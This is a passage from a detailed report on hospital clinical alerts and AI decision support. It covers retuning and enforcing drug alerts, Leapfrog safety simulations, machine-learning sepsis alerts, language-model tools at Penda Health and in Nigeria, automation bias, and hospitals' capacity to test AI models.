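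McCoy and colleagues counted alerts but did not report whether patients were safer or whether clinicians took more notice of the alerts that remained. The programme is good evidence that staff can find useless alerts if they have time and data. Some participants spent only two hours on it, but others spent 20 or more, and the organisers needed about 120 hours to prepare the first round.

### Retuning alerts

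Most of the changes at Vanderbilt kept the alert but altered when or how it appeared. For example, staff replaced a pop-up about high blood pressure in children with a marker beside the reading in the child's chart. *Best Practices for Medication Alerts*, from the American Medical Informatics Association, recommends making an alert less intrusive in this way as an alternative to removing or editing it when clinicians often override it. It also recommends that hospitals give staff a way to report unnecessary alerts and tell them the outcome of their reports.

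Some retuning fixes faulty alerts without reducing anyone's protection. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that asks nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. It fired when a diagnosis such as depression was on the patient's long-term problem list, but it should have fired based on the reason for the current admission. Another alert, meant for hospital staff admitting a patient, appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record.

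The strongest evidence for retuning comes from a trial in Dutch intensive care units. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*, by Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, sets out the trial's plan. Intensive care patients are about twice as likely as patients on general wards to receive drugs that may interact. Staff also watch them more closely, so some combinations that are risky elsewhere are acceptable there. A panel of intensive care doctors and pharmacists judged only 62% of the possible interaction alerts clinically relevant, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

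The trial introduced alerts for high-risk combinations only. Nine units switched to the new alerts in random order, so each contributed patients from before and after the change. Among 9,887 patients, the average number of high-risk combinations per 1,000 doses given fell from 35.6 before the switch to 26.2 after it. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%).

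However, only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial. The other four went from no alerts to a short list of important ones. The 12% therefore combines the effect of removing unhelpful alerts with the effect of introducing alerts, and only the first is relevant to a hospital that wants to reduce the alerts it already has.

The trial also supports local control less than it may seem to, because one panel drew up the rules and all nine units used them. The researchers then published lists of which combinations need alerts in intensive care and which do not. Tinka Bakker told Medical Xpress (2024) that other units "do not have to reinvent the wheel for themselves." The alerts were fitted to a type of ward rather than a particular hospital, and even a small intensive care unit could copy them.

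*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviewed 69 studies of alerts that appear while a clinician is prescribing, and 58 of them found that prescribing improved. Interaction alerts did worse than most, improving prescribing in only 5 of the 10 studies that isolated their effect. Eleven of the 69 studies reported patient outcomes. Seven of these found a benefit, including the Dutch trial, in which patients spent less time in intensive care. One found more surgical infections after the alerts began. Most of the 69 studies were of poor quality, and over half only compared prescribing before and after a change.

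### Enforcing alerts

A hospital that believes clinicians are ignoring an important warning may stop them from dismissing it. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested this approach in a randomised trial that began in August 2006. The warning was about prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can cause dangerous bleeding by strengthening warfarin's effect.

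The trial assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals either to the usual practice or to a "nearly hard stop", which was much harder to override than an ordinary alert but still let them order the combination. The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the usual-practice group.

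The university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Penn Medicine reports that none of them was harmed.

At the comparison group's rate, about 26 of the 194 hard-stop alerts would have succeeded, so the stricter alert changed roughly 85 more orders. There was one delayed treatment for every 21 extra changes. Whether the benefit outweighed the delays depends on how many of the 85 patients would otherwise have bled, which the trial did not establish. The trial's measure of success was also flawed, because it would have counted a clinician giving up on an order that the patient urgently needed.

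A wider review of 32 studies of hard stops, published by Powers, Shiffman and colleagues in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* in 2018, was more favourable. Patients' health improved in 79% of the studies that measured it, and the process of care improved in 88% of the studies that measured that. Hard stops worked better than softer alerts in three of the four studies that compared them. But only 11 studies reported on unintended consequences, which included delays to care, more frequent alerts and staff avoiding the blocked procedure. The other 21 may have missed delays like those that ended the Pennsylvania trial.

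The reviewers found that clinicians were happier with hard stops when they had helped design them and the hospital kept revising them. This is a reason to involve local staff even if a national body chooses which orders to block.

The Pennsylvania result also suggests that hard stops are easiest to justify when no patient should receive the order, as with an absolute contraindication. Some patients need both warfarin and the antibiotic, at least until a doctor can arrange a substitute, so blocking the combination will sometimes be wrong. A hospital that still wants to block it needs someone who can approve exceptions quickly at any hour.

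### The same dangerous orders in different hospitals

The Leapfrog Group, a US organisation that rates hospitals for employers and other purchasers of care, runs a simulation that measures the combined effect of a hospital's local choices about alerts. The hospital enters 10 to 14 fictitious patients into its working record system. Its prescribers then place a set of orders for them, many of which would harm a real patient, and note any warning that appears. The score is the share of unsafe orders that set off a correct alert. Each hospital receives a slightly different set of orders, which makes it harder to prepare for the test by adding alerts for the expected orders.

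*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that the average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* that hospitals have since improved to about 75%, and that almost 3,000 hospitals took the test in 2024. Scores from before and after 2020 are only roughly comparable because the test and its scoring changed that year. One change was to drop allergy alerts, on which nearly every hospital did well, and that alone would have lowered the average.

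The current standard in Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026) requires a hospital's software to warn about at least 60% of common, serious prescribing errors, so a hospital can meet it even if its software misses 40% of them.

Co and colleagues also separated the software from what hospitals do with it. They tested Medi-Span, a commercial database of drug dangers that hospitals connect to their record systems, with every alert turned on and before any hospital had adjusted it. They compared the result with scores from hospitals that used the same database.

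| Type of unsafe order | Every alert turned on | Hospital average, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug the patient is allergic to | 100% | 97% |
| Single dose too high | 100% | 81% |
| Interacting drugs | 100% | 78% |
| Duplicate treatment | 100% | 75% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Wrong route, such as injecting a drug meant to be swallowed | 50% | 95% |
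| All types | 94% | 66% |

Individual hospitals' overall scores ranged from 24% to 100% in 2018. The record system's vendor accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation between hospitals, and scores among hospitals with the most common system covered the same range between 2017 and 2019. The earlier national study, which included hospitals with other drug databases, put the vendor's share at 9.9%. A hospital's size, ownership and teaching status also explained little of the variation. Co and colleagues conclude that what matters is how each hospital configures the database.

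Two of the researchers work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells Medi-Span and has a reason to blame configuration, but the range of scores is hard to explain any other way. That range is the most worrying evidence against unrestricted local control, because patients at the lowest-scoring hospitals went without warnings that their hospital had already paid for. Some committees probably turned off too much, and others may never have turned on the more advanced checks.

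This result doesn't show that hospitals should return to the factory settings. The 94% came from a version that displays every possible alert, and the score has no penalty for irrelevant ones. Bates (2019), a report by developers of the test, suggests that some hospitals may achieve high scores by over-alerting. A hospital that warned about every order would score 100%, though its doctors might soon stop reading the warnings. Hospitals also did better than the database alone on wrong routes, perhaps because their ordering screens had their own checks.

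Doctors do not seem to dislike the safer systems. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023) compared Leapfrog scores with a survey of 5,689 doctors at 112 hospitals. Hospitals scored about one percentage point higher for each extra point, on a five-point scale, that doctors gave their experience of the record system. The link is too small to be of much practical use, and on average only 18% of those invited answered the survey. But it is some evidence that hospitals can catch more errors without making their software more irritating.

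### National lists of drug interactions

If hospitals differ so much, a national body could tell them which drug interactions matter. Shobha Phansalkar and colleagues published two lists of interactions for the United States. For the first, in 2012, a panel of experts considered 31 dangerous interactions and agreed on 15 that should trigger an alert in every record system. The panel included people from companies that sell drug databases and record systems, academic hospitals and federal agencies. The second list, in 2013, named 33 interactions between drug classes for which alerts should not interrupt clinicians. At one institution, these made up 36% of the interaction alerts clinicians saw.

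The first list is short because the panel included only drugs that patients should never take together. The danger of many other interactions depends on the patient's condition, the dose or the timing, so one national rule cannot cover them. Every hospital would keep the alerts on the first list and stop those on the second from interrupting anyone, and a local committee would decide about the rest.

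Hospitals did not adopt the first list consistently. In 2017, Dustin McEvoy and colleagues reported on simulated orders for the 15 dangerous combinations in 19 record systems at 13 US sites. Only 69% of the combinations produced an alert. Results varied even between sites with the same vendor, as they do in the Leapfrog test. A published list is evidently not enough if nobody checks whether hospitals follow it. The researchers tested only whether alerts appeared, not how many patients the missing alerts might have protected.

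### Using AI to choose which alerts to change

Vanderbilt's 24 volunteers took six months to review a fifth of the hospital's alerts by hand, so researchers there tried using ChatGPT. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* (2023) describes how they asked it to suggest improvements to seven alerts that Clickbusters participants had already reviewed. Five clinicians then rated 36 suggestions from ChatGPT and 29 from people, and 9 of the 20 best-rated suggestions came from ChatGPT. The clinicians found its suggestions relevant and easy to understand, but would have accepted few of them without changes. Today's language models are much more capable and might do better. The study measured clinicians' opinions of the suggestions and did not test them in patient care.

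Allergy alerts are often wrong because the record is wrong. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) looks for statements in the record that a patient has tolerated a drug. If a patient has taken penicillin without a reaction since the supposed allergy, the warning is probably false. The approach is promising because it relies on evidence about the patient, but the study is retrospective, so it cannot show whether patients would be safe if a hospital hid the alerts.

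Training a model on override logs to hide any alert that clinicians are likely to dismiss would be easier but more dangerous. A model trained on the old kidney alerts at Brigham and Women's, where most intensive care overrides were inappropriate, would learn to hide warnings that clinicians should have followed. The more accurately it predicted overrides, the more closely it would reproduce clinicians' mistakes. To avoid this, the training data would need to include reviewers' judgements of whether each override was right, or the patient's outcome.

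Before letting a model remove alerts, a hospital can run it in a silent trial while reviewers check a sample of the alerts it would remove. Suppose the model marks 3,000 alerts, and reviewers read the records for 300 of them and find none relevant. As many as 1% of the 3,000, or about 30, could still be relevant. That would hardly matter for an alert about duplicate vitamins, but if the alert warns of fatal overdoses, the hospital should read all 3,000 records or leave the alert on.

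## How clinicians respond to advice from machine-learning and language models

Clinicians answered most of the machine-learning alerts in two well-documented sepsis programmes, even though they often ignore drug alerts and cannot retrace the score behind a machine-learning alert. That is encouraging, but it also raises the worry that clinicians will accept advice they should reject.

### Two sepsis alerts that clinicians answered

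TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, is a sepsis model that Johns Hopkins introduced at two academic and three community hospitals. All five used the same model, but staff set each hospital's threshold to catch 80% of its past cases. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, a study of clinicians' experiences at one of the hospitals, reports that the version there alerted only after a sign of organ damage, because clinicians had asked for this.

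Over two years, TREWS raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient encounters. Clinicians opened 89% of the alerts and entered a judgement on them, and they did so within three hours for 73% of all alerts. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they judged.

Researchers later checked the records against a standard definition of sepsis. Among the alerts they judged, clinicians had confirmed 71% for patients who met the definition and about 25% for patients who did not, so they were fairly good at telling true alerts from false ones. They were more likely to dismiss a true alert if the patient lacked the usual symptoms, even though a warning could help most in those cases.

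In a 2022 *Nature Medicine* paper, Roy Adams and colleagues reported that in-hospital mortality among patients with sepsis was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment, if a clinician had confirmed the TREWS alert within three hours. But clinicians are likely to quickly confirm an alert for a patient with a high fever and an obvious infection, and they would probably have treated that patient quickly without any software. Everyone in the comparison had an alert, so the study can't show how many would have died without TREWS.

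Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, evaluated COMPOSER, a deep-learning model at the University of California San Diego. They studied 6,217 patients with sepsis at two emergency departments, before and after the model's alerts began in December 2022. The alerts went to nurses, who decided whether to call a doctor. Each nurse received fewer than two a month on average, partly because the model labels unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" and sends no alert for them. Nurses closed only about 6% of alerts without giving a response, and for about 55% they said they would notify a doctor immediately.

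In the five months with alerts, 9.5% of the patients with sepsis died in hospital. The statistical forecast for this period, which accounted for the season and how ill patients were, was 11.4%. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) corresponds to 22 fewer deaths. However, mortality before the alerts was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen. Both departments started using the model, so there was no comparison hospital to check the forecast against. Mortality fell significantly at the hospital that serves many poorer patients but not at the specialist referral hospital.

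Boussina and colleagues also found that patients received antibiotics sooner when the nurse promised to notify a doctor than when the alert closed without a response. This is consistent with the alerts helping, but nurses would also call a doctor more readily about patients who were plainly infected. The researchers did not examine patients without sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

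Randomised evidence is scarcer. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts measured what happened in practice. One was a randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% in the other group. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). That average depends on the quality of the underlying studies, and before-and-after comparisons like the one in San Diego can't rule out other causes. A well-run sepsis alert probably speeds up treatment, while an effect on deaths is plausible but much less certain.

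### How a hospital fits a language model to its own rules

A sepsis alert presents the clinician with one yes-or-no question, but a language model can comment on anything in the record, so a hospital has to adjust much more than an alert threshold. The hospital usually starts by writing instructions in the prompt, which might describe its patients, list the tests it can perform, summarise its protocols and give examples of good and bad advice.

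A long guideline may not fit comfortably into a prompt, so many systems use retrieval. Software splits the hospital's guidelines into passages, finds those closest to the clinician's question and gives them to the model along with the question. The hospital can then update a guideline without changing the model. But the search may find an old version, or find a rule and miss the exception on the next page.

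In a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Yu He Ke and colleagues tested language models that retrieved information from 35 local and 23 international guidelines on preparing patients for surgery. They gave ten models 14 clinical scenarios and compared the answers with those of clinicians. GPT-4 with the international guidelines did best, answering correctly 96.4% of the time, compared with 86.6% for the clinicians. This is good evidence that a model can apply a guideline it receives. It doesn't show which guideline a model would follow if a hospital supplied two that disagreed, for instance on how long before an operation a patient should stop taking a blood thinner. The hospital should state in the prompt which document takes priority.

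The supplied text can also conflict with what the model learned in training. In *ClashEval* (2024), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou gave six models documents with altered facts, including wrong drug doses. The models replaced their own correct answer with the document's wrong one more than 60% of the time, but less often when the altered fact was further from the truth.

A model may repeat an error in a hospital's guideline. It may also fail to follow a correct local rule that differs sharply from usual practice elsewhere, and such rules are the main reason to adapt a model locally. Newer models may behave differently, so a hospital should test its most unusual rules first.

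Hospitals cannot change some of the limits that developers place on their models. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, ranks OpenAI's own restrictions above the instructions of any organisation that builds on those models. If a developer has made its model cautious about large doses of opioids, a hospice may be unable to make it fully useful for dying patients.

### AI Consult at Penda Health

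The most complete account of a locally adapted language model comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training plus an internship, see most of the patients, often with no specialist to ask.

Before using language models, Penda had used software with fixed reminders. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, written by staff of Penda and OpenAI with a Nairobi County official, reports that these reminders, along with other quality work, had raised adherence to guidelines from about 40% to over 90%, but covered only some common conditions. Penda's first language-model tool ran only when clinicians pressed a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits.

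The next version, AI Consult, runs in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, OpenAI's GPT-4o model reviews the notes so far and returns one of three colours:

- Green is a tick, meaning that the model has found no problem.
- Yellow is a bell that the clinician can open or ignore, for moderate concerns.
- Red is a pop-up about a serious concern. The clinician has to acknowledge it but can then carry on without changing anything.

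Penda adapted the model to its clinics entirely through the prompt, which describes the clinics, summarises Kenyan guidelines and gives examples that set the threshold for each alert colour. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert because they affect nearly every later decision. Early versions also showed red when the patient's history was incomplete, but Penda relaxed this because clinicians would have had to change their note-taking too much. Penda also stopped the model from recommending tests that the clinics could not perform.

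Some clinicians still wanted closer agreement with Kenyan guidelines, naming meningitis and heart attacks as problem areas. One complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down.

At first, 35% to 40% of visits were "left in red" both among clinicians who could see the alerts and among colleagues for whom the tool ran silently. This meant that the model's last comment on some part of the visit was still red. Penda's reviewers thought the alerts were mostly sound, so Penda tried to get clinicians to act on them. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and managers sent clinicians their own left-in-red rates with a ranking against their peers. Penda also fixed technical faults that had delayed the alerts. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about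 40% among the others.

Clinicians in the AI group also came to trigger fewer alerts. The share of visits in which the tool's first comment on at least one part was red fell from 45% to 35% in that group but hardly changed in the other group. The clinicians may have learned better medicine from the tool, or they may have learned how to write notes that it wouldn't flag.

To measure errors, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. During the coaching period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The reduction in treatment errors works out to a fall from about 57% of visits to 49%, so the raters still found errors in nearly half of the treatment plans. Before coaching began, treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool, a difference that was not statistically significant.

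These results warrant caution. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the raters. Pairs of raters agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error. The tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, and a physician who sees only the notes may mistake better documentation for better care. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered.

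### The randomised trial at Penda

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a larger test of patients' outcomes that followed almost at once. The trial included 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Research staff phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each possible failure without seeing the AI's advice.

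Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI patients and only 9% of the others. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but the AI group had slightly more failures (102 versus 94).

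The records did improve with AI. The panel rated 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the completeness of the notes and the treatment plan.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in about 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the officers' response clinically justified in only 28% of cases. This share is much lower than reviewers usually report for overrides of drug alerts, and it suggests that the main problem at Penda was that officers used good advice too little.

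### Why better plans did not reduce treatment failures

The simplest explanation is that treatment failure was rare. Most coughs, fevers and stomach upsets get better within two weeks, even after a poor prescription. Suppose the tool prevented treatment errors in 7 of every 100 visits, roughly as in the earlier study, and one error in 50 led to a treatment failure. The 4,693 patients in the AI group would then have had about 7 fewer failures, far too few to distinguish from chance. Agweyu and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

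The outcome also depends on more than the quality of care. In the earlier Penda study, 7.9% of patients given inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. Patients who expect an antibiotic may be satisfied when they get one, even if they don't need it. A tool that discourages needless antibiotics could therefore improve care and still lead more patients to return to a clinic.

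Another possibility is that the records improved more than the care did. Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in correct antibiotic use for fever or in new diagnoses of high blood pressure, although some of these groups were small. But spending on antibiotics fell by 15 US cents per patient, which is a modest sign that prescribing changed. This saving was larger than the 4 cents per patient the model cost to run.

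The trial also added no incentives to follow the alerts, whereas in the 2025 study the benefit was clearest after coaching began. The trial started four days after the earlier rollout ended, at many of the same clinics. If some officers in the comparison group had already learned from the tool, that would have reduced the difference between the groups.

Individual patients can still benefit. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with what seemed to be a cold. The tool flagged his fast heart rate with a yellow alert, and Njeri heard a murmur when she listened to his chest. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time.

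Both Penda studies tested a locally fitted language model, but neither compared it with an unfitted one, so they can't show how much of its effect came from the fitting.

### On-site physicians and laboratory tests in Nigeria

Someone who judges care from notes alone may mistake better notes for better care, so *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) had physicians rate care plans for patients they had also examined. At two outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria, a community health worker examined each of 660 patients, wrote a care plan, and then wrote a revised plan after a language model commented on the first. A physician then examined the same patient independently, provided the actual treatment, and afterwards rated both of the worker's plans without being told which was which. A labelling error spoiled the blinding at first, so the ratings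 come only from later patients.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after seeing the model's advice, and said that it had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans but saw little improvement in the revised ones, which were better by less than one percentage point, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The revised plans left out a necessary medicine slightly less often, but included more useless tests.

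Laboratory results supported the physicians. The model's advice led workers to drop some unnecessary malaria tests but add tests for anaemia and urinary infections. Nearly all the added tests were negative, and only one of the 27 for anaemia was positive. The researchers had written the prompt to discourage excessive testing, so prompt instructions do not guarantee what a model will do.

Three academic physicians also reviewed the written plans for 59 of the patients, chosen mostly because the on-site physician had seen a serious problem or a large change. The table shows how the share of faulty plans changed after the AI's advice, according to each group.

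| Problem with the plan | Academic reviewers, from notes | On-site physicians, who saw the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 16 points lower | 4 points lower |
| Risk of short-term harm | 13 points lower | 5 points lower |
| Risk of long-term harm | 8 points lower | 7 points lower |

All the academic reviewers' figures are statistically significant, but none of the on-site physicians' are. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more treatment. The academic reviewers may have understood the long-term risk better, or the on-site physicians may have known that the patient would not keep taking the tablets. Still, most of the Penda evidence comes only from reviewing notes, and a hospital that judges a language model this way should expect an overly favourable result.

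### Automation bias

Abaluck and colleagues also used another language model to classify each piece of advice. The tool made nearly four suggestions per patient. About half would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's, and a third would have moved it further away. The researchers had warned workers that the advice might be wrong. Workers followed 37% of the suggestions that brought the plans closer and 34% of those that moved them apart, so they rejected most of the advice but were hardly better than chance at choosing which suggestions to reject.

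Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice without checking it enough, even when the advice is wrong. The Nigerian results are consistent with this bias, but the workers may instead have lacked the knowledge to judge the advice. Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice test for the bias more directly.

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a study in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. The others had correct advice, so part of the gap may come from the first group missing useful help rather than being misled.

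In an earlier experiment, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested the effects of accurate and biased AI advice separately. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a reasonably accurate model raised this by about 3 percentage points. Advice from a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11 points from the 73% baseline.

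Some clinicians also saw an explanation, a coloured map of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model. With the biased model, the map often highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. This should have warned the clinicians, but seeing the maps made no significant difference. US law exempts some software from device regulation partly because a professional can review the basis for its advice, and this experiment suggests that being able to review it is not enough. However, the clinicians were reading written cases online and might have been more careful with a patient in front of them.

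### Earned trust and unexamined acceptance

A low override rate may mean that clinicians have checked the advice and found it good, or that they have stopped checking. Suppose two wards each receive 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong, and each accepts 90, so both have an override rate of 10%. Staff on one ward accept 88 right recommendations and 2 wrong ones, while staff on the other accept 81 right and 9 wrong, as they would if they clicked "accept" nine times in ten without reading.

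A hospital can identify which wards check advice carefully by planting errors. If it showed each ward 20 recommendations that it knew to be wrong, the careful staff would accept about 4 and the others about 18. The hospital should use fictitious patients, as the Leapfrog test of drug alerts does, because a planted error in a real patient's record could affect that patient's treatment. It also needs to mix the errors with plenty of sound advice. Staff who expect a trick will check everything, and the hospital will learn little about how they work on an ordinary night shift.

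Hospitals can use blinded review with real patients. The clinician records one decision before seeing the AI's advice and another afterwards, and a reviewer judges both without knowing which is which. This shows how often the advice turned a wrong decision into a right one, and how often it did the reverse. Blinding matters because reviewers can be biased by knowing that AI was involved. In Nigeria, physicians tended to rate a plan higher if they believed AI had helped write it. Recording two decisions takes time, so a hospital would probably do it for a sample of patients.

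Without either method, a hospital can at least compare how often clinicians accept right and wrong advice. The Johns Hopkins clinicians confirmed 71% of true sepsis alerts and 25% of false ones, which suggests they were using judgement. The Nigerian health workers showed little sign of this, accepting 37% of right advice and 34% of wrong advice. The tasks were very different, since one concerned a single disease and the other the whole care plan, but in each case the gap between the two figures is more informative than the overall acceptance rate.

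Reviewers should also look at cases in which the AI raised no concern. In the 2025 Penda study, physicians found a treatment error in about a third of the visits where the tool's last comment on treatment was green, meaning no concern. A clinician who takes a green comment as approval might skip a check that would have caught the error, and an override log would not record the error because there was no warning to override.

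## Whether hospitals can do the checking, and who is responsible

Planted errors, blinded reviews and silent trials all take staff, data and time. Most US hospitals that use predictive AI say they test at least some of it on their own patients, but published figures range from 61% to 82%.

The American Hospital Association surveys hospitals every year about their technology, including what share of their predictive models they have tested on local data. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers in *Health Affairs*. According to MedTech Dive, they found that 61% of hospitals with such models had tested them for accuracy and 44% had tested them for bias, where a model makes more mistakes for some groups of patients than for others. In the 2024 survey, 82% had tested at least some models for accuracy.

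Most of that apparent jump comes from how analysts counted. The 61% seems to include only hospitals that tested most or all of their models, since *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that share as 62.6% for the same year. The table separates the two counts.

| Local testing by hospitals with predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
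| Accuracy, most or all models | 63% | 71% |
| Bias, at least a few models | 73% | 74% |
| Bias, most or all models | 44% | 57% |
| Monitoring once in use, at least a few models | Not asked | 79% |
| Monitoring once in use, most or all models | Not asked | 58% |

The share of hospitals that did any testing hardly changed, and the improvement came mainly from hospitals testing more of their models. Everson and colleagues got somewhat lower figures from the 2024 survey, such as 65.6% for accuracy, after including hospitals whose models run outside the record system. They found that 47% of hospitals did all three kinds of check on most or all of their models, while at 33% none of the three covered most models.

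All these figures rest on what one person at each hospital reported. Nong and colleagues warn that excitement about AI and concern about bias may have led hospitals to overstate what they do. The survey has no question about how a hospital tested a model or what it found, so a glance at one month's alerts could count the same as a six-month silent trial. It also accepts tests on data from the hospital "or health system", so a 25-bed hospital can truthfully answer yes when its parent company tested the model only on patients in the city. In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, while only about 3% said that nobody had.

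The questions about testing cover only predictive models. Everson and colleagues found that 28% of the hospitals with none of the three habits were using generative AI in 2024, before its use grew rapidly in 2025.

### Which hospitals fall behind

The next table shows the share of hospitals that ran each check on most or all of their predictive models in 2024.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring |
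|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |

Belonging to a system seems to matter much more than size. System members led independent hospitals in accuracy testing by 35 percentage points, up from 22 a year earlier, while the gap between the largest and smallest hospitals was only 9 points. The wording of the question may explain part of the system members' lead, but a shared data team is also a real advantage.

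Independent hospitals are also much less likely to use predictive AI (37%, against 86% of system members). Combined with the testing figures, this means that about 22% of all independent hospitals and 21% of all system members had predictive AI that they did not consistently test for accuracy. Patients at independent hospitals were therefore about as likely as those at system hospitals to encounter a poorly tested model, though that could change quickly if independent hospitals buy more AI before they learn to test it.

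According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong and colleagues suggest that a hospital might skip testing because it lacks money or technical skill, underestimates the harm a model could do, has no financial incentive, or believes that nobody requires a test. Hospitals with high operating margins tested more. Healthcare Dive quotes the researchers' concern about a "growing digital divide". Money is unlikely to become easier to find for rural hospitals, 757 of which are at risk of closing, according to Medical Economics' *Diagnostic AI tops ECRI's annual patient safety list* (2026).

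### What it costs to test one model

Few hospitals have published how much work a test takes. The most useful estimate comes from Stanford, where Jonathan Lu and colleagues audited two models that identify patients who may be near the end of life. They reported in *Frontiers in Digital Health* in 2022 that the audit took 115 person-hours over eight to ten months. It was worth doing because it showed that Epic's model flagged fewer than 30% of the hospital patients whom doctors expected to die, while Stanford's own model flagged more than two-thirds.

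That is about 58 hours per model, or roughly $5,800 if skilled work costs $100 an hour. A hospital with 20 models would need about 1,150 hours for one round of tests, more than half a year of full-time work. The 25-bed hospital probably has fewer models, but it may have nobody who can extract the data. Even at Stanford, the most common obstacles were access to data and poor records of patients' ethnicity and other characteristics. These obstacles probably explain the long delay better than the hours of work do.

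Changing a model costs more than testing it. *Development and validation of artificial intelligence models for early detection*, a 2024 study of infections after surgery, found that updating a model with local data significantly improved its ranking of patients at two academic hospitals. But each site needed many records, laborious data cleaning and continued monitoring. The study gives no cost. At Duke, Mark Sendak and colleagues estimated in 2017 that it had cost about $217,000 to deploy a single tool for finding and managing patients with chronic kidney disease.

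### Sharing the work

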